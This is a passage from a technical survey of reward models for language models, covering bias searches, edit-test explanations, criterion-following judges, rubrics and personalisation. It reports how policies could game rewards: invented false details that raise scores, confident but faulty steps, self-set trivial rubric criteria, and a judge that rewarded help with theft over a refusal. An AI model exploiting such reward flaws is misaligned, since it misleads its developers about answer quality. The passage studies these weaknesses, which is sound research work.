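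They applied this to the Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. Of 17 candidate biases, 10 held up on new prompts. On questions about political opinions, for example, the model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. The search found this bias by luck, after a typo in one sampled answer led it from spelling mistakes to repeated words and then to extra spaces.

The reward model also had a more worrying bias towards invented details. When users asked about events that never happened, adding specific false details to an answer raised its score by 2.5 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2.5-point lead means a 92% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, but Claude preferred the version with false details only 16% of the time.

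Such a search cannot show that a model has no other biases. Wang and colleagues found candidate biases in only 7 of 20 topics, and some preferences appeared only in certain settings. For instance, the model strongly favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mix of prompts. Not every bias affects training, since a policy that never writes triple spaces cannot learn to exploit a preference for them.

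### RewardExplainer

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to explain individual scores, using edit tests as feedback. The explainer reads a prompt and two answers and proposes behaviours that might have earned one answer the higher score. To test each behaviour, another language model adds it to the lower-scored answer, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scored answer, which should lower the score.

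The explainer first learned to imitate proposals by GPT-4o. It then proposed behaviours for 4,000 new pairs, and He and colleagues used DPO to make proposals that passed both edits more probable than ones that did not. They tested the result on 300 further pairs, with three proposals for each. The ranges below cover three scalar reward models and, for RewardExplainer, three base models:

| Source of the proposals | Adding raised the score | Removing lowered the score | Both |
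|---|---|---|---|
| Preset list of attributes | 25–30% | 26–28% | 19–23% |
| GPT-4o | 46–50% | 44–47% | 35–38% |
| RewardExplainer, before training on edit results | 37–50% | 33–50% | 25–40% |
| RewardExplainer, after training on edit results | 53–65% | 46–59% | 38–48% |

Training on the results of edits clearly helped, but even the best explainer usually failed at least one of the two tests. Any score change in the predicted direction also counts as a success, however small. If irrelevant edits raised and lowered scores equally often, and the two edits were independent, 25% of proposals would pass both tests by chance. The real chance rate could be higher or lower, since clumsy editing may itself lower scores. He and colleagues made random edits, but used them only to compare the quality of the rewriting.

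The proposals did much better on an easier test. When a language model saw only a proposed behaviour and the two answers, it picked the higher-scored answer for 82–92% of the trained explainers' proposals. So the explainers usually described a real difference between the answers, but that difference often did not change the score as predicted. The rationales of generative reward models could have the same problem.

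In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. The reward model scored two answers. It gave 4.81 to one that works through the equation in steps and concludes that v = 24, and 2.39 to one that gives only v = 4 and a confidence of 95%. Both answers are wrong, as the correct solution is v = −1.

The explainer proposed that the model rewards a step-by-step explanation. Adding one to the short answer raised its score by 1.31, to 3.70. Removing the steps from the long answer lowered its score by 3.59, to 1.23, below the short answer's original score. The steps therefore account for the long answer's lead, even though they contain the mistake. This gives developers good reason to worry that a policy could earn reward by writing out confident but faulty steps.

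The explainer also proposed that the model rewards restating the equation and simplifying each step. Removing the restatement lowered the long answer's score by 0.47, and removing the simplification lowered it by 1.00. Together with the reduction from removing the steps, these add up to 5.05, about twice the original gap of 2.42, so the three reductions cannot each explain a separate part of the gap. Removing the steps presumably also removes the simplification.

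Edits can change more than the behaviour under test. In another example, the proposed behaviour was inviting the user to say which type of wave they meant. The editor replaced an irrelevant question, "Are there water waves on the moon?", with one about types of wave, and the score rose by 2.47. Removing a similar invitation from the other answer lowered its score by only 0.31, so much of the rise may have come from deleting the question about the moon. Yet two language models rated the edits above 9 out of 10 on average for changing only what they should.

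He and colleagues also used the explanations to correct the reward models. They looked for cases where a model disagreed with human preferences and the proposed behaviour passed both edits, then trained the model on pairs in which the worse answer showed that behaviour. One model's accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on the explanations. The explanations mattered more on a second benchmark, which tested for biases, where accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.5% with them and to 70.1% with ordinary data.

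### Edit tests compared with rationales

RewardExplainer narrows the difference between scalar and generative reward models by giving developers written reasons for a scalar model's score. Its reasons have one advantage, because the explainer learned from whether its proposals predicted changes in the score, while most generative reward models learn only from whether their verdicts were right. But the explainer writes only after the score exists, while a generative model's rationale may have helped produce its verdict.

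An edit test can show that a behaviour affects the score, but only if someone thought to test that behaviour. A rationale comes with every verdict, without anyone having to suggest behaviours to test. However, nobody has checked whether the reasons it gives affected the verdict, and it may leave out the same biases that a search for behaviours to test would miss.

Testing three behaviours for one pair takes six rewrites, so edit tests are too slow to run on every pair. Developers would have to test a sample and look for patterns. From 100 pairs, He and colleagues derived 15 general preferences of one reward model, including those for direct answers, ordered steps and a friendly, validating tone. A list like this is much easier to review than a million separate rationales, although it may leave out rare preferences.

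Researchers could combine the two methods by testing the reasons in a generative model's rationale. If a judge's rationale gives an advert's length of under 100 characters as the reason for choosing it, a researcher could lengthen the advert past that limit and see whether the verdict changes. Nobody seems to have published such a test. He and colleagues explained only scalar models, and Wang and colleagues leave generative reward models to future work. Zhou and colleagues came close when they rewrote answers to plant cues for trained generative judges, but they measured the effect on verdicts and did not compare it with the stated reasons.

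Random variation would make the test harder for generative judges than for scalar models. A single run of a scalar model is enough to detect a change of 0.3 points. With a generative judge, even after 32 samples, the share of samples favouring one answer has a margin of error of up to 17 percentage points.

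## Changing verdicts by changing the written criteria

An edit test changes an answer while keeping the reward model's standard fixed. To test whether a reward model adapts to written criteria without retraining, a developer has to rewrite the criteria and keep the answers the same.

### One pair, two standards

Yu and colleagues illustrate their model, RewardAnything, with a user who asks how to learn Python effectively. One answer, a single sentence, recommends a tutorial, daily practice on small projects and a forum. Another gives a comprehensive approach in numbered steps. The criterion "I prefer clear, concise, and helpful responses" favours the short answer. Another criterion from their collection, which encourages detailed answers with illustrative examples, should favour the long one.

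An ordinary scalar reward model doesn't read the criterion, so if it gives the short answer 1.2 and the long one 1.9, the long one wins whatever the developer wants. RewardAnything does read it. On its scale from 1 to 5, it might give the short answer 5 and the long one 3 under the first criterion, but 2 and 5 under the second. (All these scores are illustrative.)

Reversals like this are a strict test because a model that ignores the criterion scores exactly 50%, however well it judges overall quality. With only one criterion per pair, such a model can often pick the right answer just because that answer is better overall.

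Reversals can also be partial. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that takes its standard from example preferences in its input. The researchers flip some of the examples and check how often the model follows the flipped preference on new pairs. If they flip 30% of the examples, the model should follow the flipped preference on 30% of the new pairs.

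### RewardAnything and RABench

Yu and colleagues wrote 200 criteria by hand, covering content, structure, tone, logic and style. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for their benchmark, RABench. Ten language models wrote answers to each prompt, all trying to meet the same criterion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored and ranked the answers, and an algorithm merged their rankings. Two people checked each merged ranking. The 1,002 rankings that both accepted are equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

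RewardAnything starts from Qwen3-8B. It reads the criterion, the prompt and all the answers together, reasons about them, and then writes a score for each answer and a ranking. During training, GRPO rewarded it mainly for matching the merged judgments of the same four models, with larger penalties for swapping answers that were far apart in quality. The accuracies on RABench's unseen criteria were as follows:

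| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| RewardAnything, reasoning switched off | 73.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% |
| FsfairX, a scalar model | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, without further training | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything, trained and tested without criteria | 67.4% |
| Skywork, a scalar model | 63.0% |

An 8-billion-parameter model thus came within a point of GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 helped to label both the benchmark and RewardAnything's training data, so both scores partly measure agreement with that panel of judges. (Gemini was on the panel too and did much worse, so membership doesn't guarantee a high score.)

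Without the criteria, RewardAnything still judged two thirds of the pairs correctly, presumably because answers that follow a criterion well also tend to be better in general. Including the criteria raised its accuracy by 14.5 points to 81.9%, so it clearly uses them, but much of its accuracy doesn't depend on them.

Switching off the reasoning lowered performance by 8 points, and Yu and colleagues take this as confirmation that reasoning is integral to applying criteria. However, the model had been trained to reason before scoring, so the test used it in a way it had not been trained for. A model trained from the start to score without reasoning might have shown a smaller drop.

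Yu and colleagues also used RewardAnything to train a policy, another copy of Qwen3-8B, with 2,000 prompts, one long criterion and no preference labels. The criterion required the policy to refuse harmful requests, answer safe requests that merely look harmful, and refuse gently while offering alternatives. After training, the policy wrongly refused slightly fewer safe requests, still refused most unsafe ones, and did so more constructively. It also did better than a policy trained with a Skywork scalar model.

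Its answers also ranked higher for quality when GPT-4.1 judged them, but GPT-4.1 may favor the same qualities as a reward model it helped train. The experiment is good evidence that a written criterion can steer training. It provides little evidence about whether written reasons help, because the Skywork model had not learned to apply criteria at all.

### The same criterion without written reasons

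Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, built a reward model that judges answers against a written criterion without writing out its reasons. To make the training data, they used DeepSeek-V3 to extract criteria from human annotators' comments in HelpSteer3, note whether the answer met each one, and quote the supporting words from the comment. After heavy filtering, about 33,000 training examples remained, with 1,414 different criteria. Most criteria were single words such as "clarity".

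The 70-billion-parameter model, based on Llama, learned to judge whether an answer meets a criterion by replying only "Yes" or "No". Its reward is log P(Yes) − log P(No), essentially the conversion from probability to reward that Mahan and colleagues proposed. Wang and colleagues call this a scalar model because they use only the number, although it works much like GRAM's verdict-only design. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason step by step before its "Yes" or "No", and calculated its reward the same way.

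To compare them, the paper introduces PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs of answers. For each pair, three annotators all agreed that one answer met a criterion and the other did not. The seven criteria include clarity, factual accuracy, relevance and avoiding repetition.

| Reward model | Reads a criterion | Writes reasons | PrincipleBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, "Yes" or "No" only | Yes | No | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 |
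| Bradley–Terry model, similar data | No | No | 89.5 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, with reasoning | Yes | Yes | 83.8 | 86.2 | 81.4 |
| RewardAnything | Yes | Yes | 73.5 | 83.1 | 62.6 |

(The RM-Bench score for RewardAnything is a correction. Yu and colleagues reported 86.4%, but they had averaged over prompts instead of over the benchmark's four subject areas.)

The model that wrote no reasons scored 7.8 points higher on PrincipleBench than the one that did, too large a difference to attribute to chance. It also took less than a tenth of a second per task, while the reasoning models took more than ten seconds. Evidently, a reward model doesn't have to write reasons to apply a criterion. But reasoning helped on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which mostly test correctness.

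The two models differ in more than design, since the one without reasons is more than twice the size and has a different base. Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models put too much weight on correctness because they learned to reason on mathematics and code. This fits the reasoning model's much lower scores on relevance (79.7% against 94.9%) and repetition (82.1% against 100%). But it was also worse at judging factual accuracy (84.0% against 89.4%), which too much weight on correctness can't explain.

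PrincipleBench has the same weakness as RABench, to a greater degree. The Bradley–Terry model scored 89.5% without being given the criterion. That is only about ten pairs behind the best model, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance.

Results with different wordings test the use of criteria more directly, and they are less encouraging. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, the model without reasons scored 74.0% with the criterion "accuracy" and 70.1% with "accuracy of information". On the reasoning questions, it scored 69.4% with "accuracy of information" and 74.5% when Wang and colleagues used "ethical compliance", which has no obvious bearing on those questions. Each difference amounts to five or six pairs, so both may be noise. If they are real, the model responds to a criterion's wording without reliably applying its meaning.

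Current evidence suggests that these models adapt because the criterion is in their input. The main evidence that written reasons also contribute is Yu and colleagues' result with the reasoning switched off, which has the flaw described above.

The policy experiments in *RLBFF* also don't show which of the two criterion-reading models is the better source of reward, because Wang and colleagues trained a different policy with the model that gives no reasons. With the reasoning model, they trained a Qwen policy whose score on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 44.0% to 55.6%. The same policy reached only 47.5% when trained with the Bradley–Terry model.

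### Criteria for each prompt

A single standard can't say much about what a good answer to a particular question should contain. Many developers therefore use a separate list of criteria, usually called a rubric, for each prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, contrast this with a constitution, a fixed set of principles for all prompts. With a rubric, the reward is typically a weighted sum,

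reward = Σ wₖ · sₖ

where sₖ is the answer's mark on criterion k and wₖ is the weight of that criterion.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a template for instructing a language model how to write such lists. A judge receives the question, the answer and one criterion at a time, and marks the criterion "yes", "part" or "no". Suppose a user asks for an explanation of rainbows for a ten-year-old in under 100 words. The criteria might be a correct explanation (weight 5), the word limit (3) and simple vocabulary (2). If the marks are "yes", "no" and "part", and "part" counts as half, the reward is 5 + 0 + 1 = 6 out of 10. A developer can see that the answer lost three points for its length, even if the judge doesn't explain its marks.

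*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends weighted criteria that draw on expert knowledge, cover common mistakes as well as strengths, and can each be judged alone. The survey *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026) reports that the same project got better results when the judge read the whole list and gave one overall score. Without separate marks, however, developers can't see which criterion decided the reward. When separate marks are simply added up, strengths on minor points can make up for a dangerous answer, so some systems let a safety failure override the other marks.

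### What developers report

DeepSeek has moved furthest in this direction. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model, with voting, as its own judge on open-ended questions. Six votes raised its RewardBench score from 87.0% to 89.6%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company no longer uses scalar reward models for tasks whose answers are hard to check. Instead, it prepares training data with rubrics, and the policy acts as the generative reward model, learning to judge and to answer at the same time.

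DeepSeek credits this method with robust scoring and better performance from few human annotations, but its description doesn't compare the method with a scalar model. Using one model to both write and judge answers is also risky, because mistakes it can't detect while writing an answer may also go undetected when it judges that answer.

NVIDIA says it chose a generative reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) because the design generalises better and reduces reward hacking. It trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO to judge answers, and the model's accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench rose steadily during training. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the judge reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each for general helpfulness and ranks them. The paper mentions no criteria for individual prompts. NVIDIA discourages long answers by adjusting the scores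 for length and adding a bonus for conciseness. These adjustments happen outside the reward model, although brevity is a standard example of what a written criterion could change.

Shan and Shao also list Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 among the models whose developers use rubrics in training, and note that these practices are only partly documented. DeepSeek and NVIDIA report their judges' accuracy on fixed benchmarks, which doesn't show whether the verdicts would change correctly under new criteria.

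### Vague and conflicting criteria

Yu and colleagues tested different wordings of the criterion on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. RewardAnything scored 82.5% when the criterion was correctness alone and 81.6% when length counted only as a tiebreaker. It did notably worse when the criterion gave correctness and length equal weight. The answers were the same each time, so the wording must have changed the verdicts.

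Telling the reward model to prefer "accurate and detailed" answers sometimes worked less well than the nearly empty criterion "Good responses are preferred". The best criterion ranked the desired qualities by importance and added that a correct, concise answer always beats an incorrect, detailed one. People writing criteria therefore need to anticipate when these qualities will conflict.

One of Yu and colleagues' examples shows how RewardAnything can mishandle a conflict between the written criterion and its standing instructions, which tell it not to endorse harmful content. The criterion asks for gentle teasing, and the user asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation. RewardAnything gave 1 out of 5 to a plain refusal, for being too serious, and 2 to an answer that opened playfully and then listed tools for the theft. Yet in the same output it ranked the refusal higher. A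 policy trained on those scores would receive a higher reward for helping with the theft than for refusing. A reader can notice the contradiction only by checking the scores against the ranking.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge can mark the same answer differently on one criterion depending on which other criteria it assesses at the same time. Judging each criterion separately avoids this but requires running the judge more times.

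Some preferences persist regardless of the written criteria. When Wang and colleagues tested RewardAnything on JudgeBench, using criteria that didn't mention the order of the answers, it picked the better answer 77.1% of the time when that answer came first and 65.1% when it came second.

### Criteria that nobody checks

People can't write a rubric for every training prompt, so language models write most of them. In their survey, Liu and colleagues warn that a rubric that leaves out an important requirement can produce a misleading reward even when the feedback reads well. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical criteria, which mostly rewarded answers for what they included, are an example.

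*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) points out that a policy that writes its own criteria could earn more reward by setting itself a few trivial requirements. To prevent this, the paper also rewards answers for meeting an outside rubric.

Developers can instead train a separate model to write criteria. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) rewards such a model when its rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected, and adds a second reward based on a language model's rating of the rubric. The first reward resembles outcome supervision and has the same weakness, because a bad rubric can still rank two reports correctly. *Open Rubric System* (2026) notes that criteria derived from preferred and rejected answers can reflect accidental features of those choices. If the preferred answers tended to be longer, "gives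 a thorough treatment" might become a criterion, which would write the existing bias toward length into the rubric.

Model-written criteria can work as well as human ones. In *Writer-R1* (2026), language models revised pieces of writing using criteria from either a small trained model or people. The model's criteria did as well as the human ones with DeepSeek-V3 and slightly better with two later versions, by 0.022 and 0.026 on scores of about 0.85. But these criteria were used to guide revisions, and as a reward they would also have to withstand a policy optimised to exploit them.

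One safeguard, used in *C2* (2026), is to have the judge decide whether a rubric is helpful or misleading before using it. This might catch a bad rubric, but it also lets the judge reject a good one that conflicts with its own preferences, which makes the written criteria less binding.

### Who chooses, and who can object

If a reward model can follow any criterion, someone still has to decide whose criteria it should follow. RewardAnything's researchers wrote all of its criteria. *RLBFF* used a seemingly more representative source, comments from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 regions. Wang and colleagues kept a criterion only if every annotator of the same answer had raised something similar. This filter was the main reason that 1.2 million extracted criteria shrank to about 100,000. It removes individual annotators' mistakes, but also concerns that only one of them had.

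Supporters of written criteria can reply that the choice of standard is at least visible. A preference dataset also contains a standard, but it is spread over tens of thousands of unexplained choices. If a developer writes "Correctness is paramount", a critic can object to it before training begins. This advantage holds even if the reward model's rationales are unfaithful.

Being able to read the criteria helps critics more with a short constitution than with per-prompt rubrics. The public collection WildChecklists has about 130,000 checklists, and reading them all at one a minute would take more than a year of full-time work. Critics could more easily examine the template that produces the criteria and then a sample of those criteria. The template in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, for instance, requires criteria that an answer can't satisfy through length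 or keywords alone, and critics could check whether the sample meets that requirement.

Reading the criteria still shows only what the developer asked for. *PReMISE* (2026) warns that several judges can misread a rubric in the same way, and that even a rubric that predicts people's preferences among ordinary answers can give high scores to answers written to exploit its wording. Critics would also need to see the answers that scored well under a criterion to find out what it rewards in practice.

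## Adapting to the preferences of individuals and groups

Written criteria help a user only if someone has written down what that user prefers, and many users could not say in advance whether they want a proof or a worked example.

### The average user and the alternatives

When one user prefers formal answers and another prefers casual ones, a reward model trained on both users' choices gives the two styles about the same score. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out that averaging their preferences this way satisfies neither user.

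Developers can instead give the reward model a written profile of the user along with the prompt, or a record of the user's past choices. They can also learn numerical weights for each user, without any text. The reward model then scores every answer on a few shared features, φ, and combines these scores using the weights, w, of user u:

r(u, x, y) = Σ wₖ(u) · φₖ(x, y)

Suppose a formal answer scores 0.9 for formality and 0.5 for detail, and a casual one scores 0.2 and 0.6. A user who weights formality at 2 and detail at 1 prefers the formal answer, by 2.3 to 1.0. A user who weights formality at −2 and detail at 1 prefers the casual one, by 0.2 to −1.3. Averaging the two users' weights gives 0 for formality and 1 for detail, so formality no longer affects the result, and the formal answer scores 0.5 and the casual one 0.6.

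A developer fits these weights to the user's recorded choices, as with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. New users have made few choices, so it helps to draw on those of earlier users. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) built a tutoring system and tested it on language models playing students. For each of 24 questions, the system shows the student two answers in different teaching styles. It starts from patterns in earlier students' choices and updates its estimate of the student's preferences after each new choice. Compared with picking styles at random, it cut the avoidable loss in how well the answers suited the students by 44% to 48%. It did this without writing a description of their preferences.

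### Finding the relevant facts in a profile

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu et al., 2025) tests how well reward models use written profiles of people's values and style preferences. Its 288 profiles combine 18 sets of values, taken from people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, with 16 sets of preferences about length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. GPT-4o wrote answers to 24 questions, such as whether family is important, taking different positions in different styles. Combining the profiles with the questions, four style variations and six kinds of answer pair gives 165,888 comparisons, but the small number of questions limits how far the results generalise.

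The six reward models were four prompted judges and two Skywork scalar models. A full profile contains about 200 statements of values and four of style, most of them irrelevant to any one question. With full profiles, even the best model chose the right answer less than 75% of the time, compared with over 99% when the profile contained only the relevant facts.

This gap exaggerates the difficulty because Ghate and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4.1 had answered perfectly from the relevant facts. A similar model given those facts is therefore almost certain to score near-perfectly. A fairer comparison would test the same model with full and shortened profiles on unfiltered pairs. Even so, an accuracy below 75% on pairs this clear is poor.

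Asking the judges to reason before choosing helped only some of them. When the profile included values, reasoning raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy by 5 to 6 points and Qwen 2.5 7B's by 2 to 4. The gains were smaller when the profile covered only style. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B did not improve, but Gemini may not have been able to reason at enough length, because the researchers had switched off its thinking mode and limited its output length.

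Where reasoning worked, it seems to have helped the judge pick out the relevant statement. One profile included the statement "God is not important in my life". GPT-4.1 mini chose an answer that affirmed faith when it judged without reasoning, but with reasoning it cited the statement and chose an answer that acknowledged secular alternatives.

The models also followed style more readily than values. In some pairs, one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, and the prompt did not say which mattered more. On average, the models chose the answer in the preferred style about 66% of the time. The result was similar when Ghate and colleagues cut the profile to four statements of each kind, so the number of value statements doesn't explain it. A policy trained on such rewards could learn to match users' preferred style while contradicting their values.

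In *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), working out the criteria was again the hard part. The benchmark has 2,830 questions from different users, each with criteria for what that user needed. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that met the criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. When it was later given the criteria, it picked the answer that met them 98% to 99% of the time. Without any information about the user, it averaged 75%, the best result of any model tested.

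Written reasons gave no clear advantage when the user was unknown. InternLM2-7B, a scalar model, averaged 70.9%, compared with 67.8% for the better of two RM-R1 models and 70.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three scores are well above 50%, partly because personal criteria overlap with general good sense. The answers also differed somewhat in quality. On questions about society and culture, human raters gave the right answers 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the wrong ones 4.30.

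Adding the user's past questions to the prompt made the reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned this history into a short list of criteria, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level. The scalar models could take these criteria as input too. Putting a user's preferences into words can therefore help, but the reward model doesn't have to do this itself.

### P-GenRM: criteria from past choices

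Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, trained a generative reward model that reads a sample of a user's past choices, along with any preferences the user has stated, and writes a short persona suited to the current question. It derives weighted criteria from the persona, scores each answer against them and adds up the weighted scores. The same person can therefore get different criteria for different questions, such as brevity while driving and expressiveness in a casual chat.

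The model was first trained on examples written by OpenAI's o3. It was then trained with GRPO, where it received one point for the right verdict and another language model awarded up to half a point for how well the evaluation covered the user's known preferences. Finally, it was trained on a growing share of difficult pairs.

The tests used choices that people had made between chatbots' answers in two collections, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. All the models below have 8 billion parameters:

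| Reward model | Information about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | None | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| VPL | Numerical description inferred from choices | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| PAL | Mixture of typical preferences | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| GPO | Examples of the user's choices | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| Scalar model with SynthesizeMe | Persona written by a language model | 69.8% | 62.8% |
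| P-GenRM, one judgment | Persona and criteria it writes itself | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 24 judgments | The same, plus similar users' choices | 75.9% | 68.1% |

P-GenRM did best, though its lead over the scalar model with a written persona is more secure on PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, where it is only about one standard error. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which had no information about individual users, beat VPL, PAL and GPO by 5 to 10 points. Evidently, much of what these tests measure is shared taste, and a personal model that learns that taste poorly can lose more than it gains from personalisation.

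Learning from o3's examples added 10 points on Chatbot Arena and 5 on PRISM. Reinforcement learning added 4 points on Chatbot Arena and 7 on PRISM, and practice on difficult pairs added about 1.5 on each. Within reinforcement learning, removing the reward for right verdicts lowered scores by 2 to 3 points, and removing the reward for covering the user's preferences lowered them by about 1. All these versions wrote personas and criteria, so the comparisons do not measure how much writing them contributed.

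On Chatbot Arena, general reasoning raised an untrained Llama model's accuracy from 56.4% to 57.1%, and giving it the user's past choices raised it to 58.5%. Asking it to write a persona and criteria as well raised it to 62.2%. This suggests that writing these helps, but the last prompt could also include preferences the user had stated, so the model may have had more information.

P-GenRM's accuracy also depends on the individual's own history. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that history with those of eight similar users and averaged the results, accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, below the Bradley–Terry model on both.

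The best results come from combining 16 judgments based on the user's own history with eight based on similar users' histories. Using 32 judgments from the user's own history did almost as well, at 75.6% and 67.7%, so much of the benefit may come from averaging more judgments. As with voting, no single rationale explains the result, and eight of the 24 rationales are about other people's preferences.

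### One history, two convincing arguments

A rationale about someone's taste is particularly hard to check. In *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*, Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026) had a language model use the same viewing history to argue both that a Netflix viewer would play something from a recommended row and that the viewer would skip the row. In 77% of the 1,246 pairs of arguments, neither side contained a factual error. For one viewer who skipped the row, recent light-hearted viewing supported "play", while a longer-standing taste for intense drama supported "skip".

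The researchers had asked for both arguments, so the experiment shows that the model can invent a justification, but not how often it does so unprompted. It also shows that a reader who has confirmed every fact in a personal rationale still needs the user's behaviour to tell whether the conclusion is right. Training on real behaviour raised the judge's score by 32% and brought it level with Netflix's existing predictor. A teacher model that had been given each outcome wrote the training rationales, so the trained judge's fluency is not evidence that its rationales are faithful.

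### Personalisation without written reasons

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, tested a much smaller alternative, a ranking model with 2.8 million parameters that generates no text. It takes as input a language model's internal representations of the question, the user's profile and a proposed answer, and outputs a score. The researchers used it to pick the best of 64 answers, and measured the quality of its picks by their word overlap with what the user had written. It beat four scalar reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on all nine datasets.

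On three sets of reviews, they also compared it with several personal reward models and with a judge whose prompt included a persona inferred from the user's choices. The results for Amazon reviews were typical:

| Method of choosing | Word overlap (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|
| Judge with a persona | 0.196 |
| Judge without a persona | 0.203 |
| LoRe, per-user weights | 0.250 |
| PReF, per-user weights | 0.260 |
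| VPL | 0.263 |
| Small ranking model | 0.264 |
| GPO | 0.269 |

The judge with a persona achieved only 1% to 2% of the possible improvement over a random pick. However, this comparison of written reasons with numerical weights was unfair, because the judge was an untrained Llama model, while the others had learned from labels based on word overlap, which the test also measured. Word overlap also rewards imitating a user's phrasing, even though the user may prefer an answer that shares few words with the reference text.

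The per-user parameters made almost no difference either. When Ma and colleagues gave each user someone else's parameters or example choices, the overlap changed by at most 0.0008 for every trained method. The methods had apparently learned what a high-scoring review looks like in general. Ma and colleagues suggest that there was little personal information left to add, because the language model had already seen the user's profile when it wrote the 64 answers.

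VPL and GPO nearly matched or beat the best alternatives here but did far worse than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model in the P-GenRM experiments. Ranking personalisation methods from a single paper is therefore risky. The swap also shows that a model can score well with the wrong user's parameters, so accuracy alone is poor evidence of personalisation.

### A shopping assistant on Taobao

In *E-GenRM*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report using a personal generative reward model in a commercial product, the shopping assistant on Alibaba's Taobao. They collected a month of data on more than 120 kinds of user behaviour and grouped it into shopping tasks that ended in a purchase. The product a user bought indicated which recommendation that user preferred. GPT-5.6-Sol then wrote example evaluations to train E-GenRM.

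E-GenRM infers weighted criteria from a user's behaviour, scores both answers on each criterion and cites evidence for the scores. A fixed formula adds up the weighted scores and picks the winner. The criterion scores therefore determine the verdict, as they do in ArmoRM, but the written explanations may not account for the individual scores.

On 373 shopping decisions that experts had labelled, the 27-billion-parameter version scored 82.6%, compared with 66.2% for a Bradley–Terry model built from the same base model and shopping pairs. The smaller version, with 9 billion parameters, shows where such a gap comes from:

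| Version with 9 billion parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 57.9% |
| Generative, trained on labels only | 63.3% |
| Trained on written evaluations | 68.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.2% |
| After practice on difficult personal choices | 78.8% |

Training on written evaluations thus accounts for about 5 of the 21 points, and some of those may come from GPT-5.6-Sol's knowledge. The Bradley–Terry model was also a weak representative of scalar models. A Skywork scalar model with 8 billion parameters and no training on shopping scored 76.9%, with only seven fewer correct decisions than the final 9-billion-parameter version.

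In a 14-day trial on Taobao, an assistant trained with E-GenRM raised user satisfaction by 2.33 percentage points (p = 0.008) and the rate of effective assistance by 1.39 points (p = 0.04). This evidence is valuable because it comes from real customers, while most studies of reward models use only benchmarks. However, Sun and colleagues do not describe the control group's assistant. If that assistant did not receive the same additional training, the gains could come from the training in general rather than from E-GenRM's written criteria.

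The trial did not isolate the effect of written reasons, because it had no group whose assistant was trained on the same data with a reward model that didn't write reasons. The new assistant also showed product cards more often, and its slowest responses were 18% faster, both of which could have pleased customers.

An offline comparison provides little evidence that personalisation was E-GenRM's main benefit. Sun and colleagues used GRPO to train one version of the assistant with E-GenRM and another with a Gemini judge adjusted to match experts. An Alibaba evaluation model scored the two versions 0.529 and 0.528 for personalisation, both up from 0.486 before training. The E-GenRM version did better on product suitability and general response quality.

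### Built-in leanings

A reward model also has preferences of its own, which matter most when it has little information about the user. Without a user profile, the models that Ghate and colleagues tested favoured answers that gave little importance to God, national pride or respect for authority. Five of the six preferred longer answers, while Gemini preferred concise ones.

On the survey's map of values, the models' choices fell in the region that combines secular values with an emphasis on self-expression. That region contains 29% of the roughly 94,000 people surveyed, while 41% are in the opposite region, which combines traditional values with an emphasis on physical and economic security. Profiles did not completely remove this leaning, and the models remained 1 to 2 points more accurate for secular users.

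Collecting more representative preferences may not be enough to correct such leanings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compared ten scalar models and found that those built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference persisted even when the preference data and training were identical. It also appears in the word probabilities of the Llama and Gemma models themselves, so generative reward models built on them probably inherit it too.

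### Stereotypes and privacy

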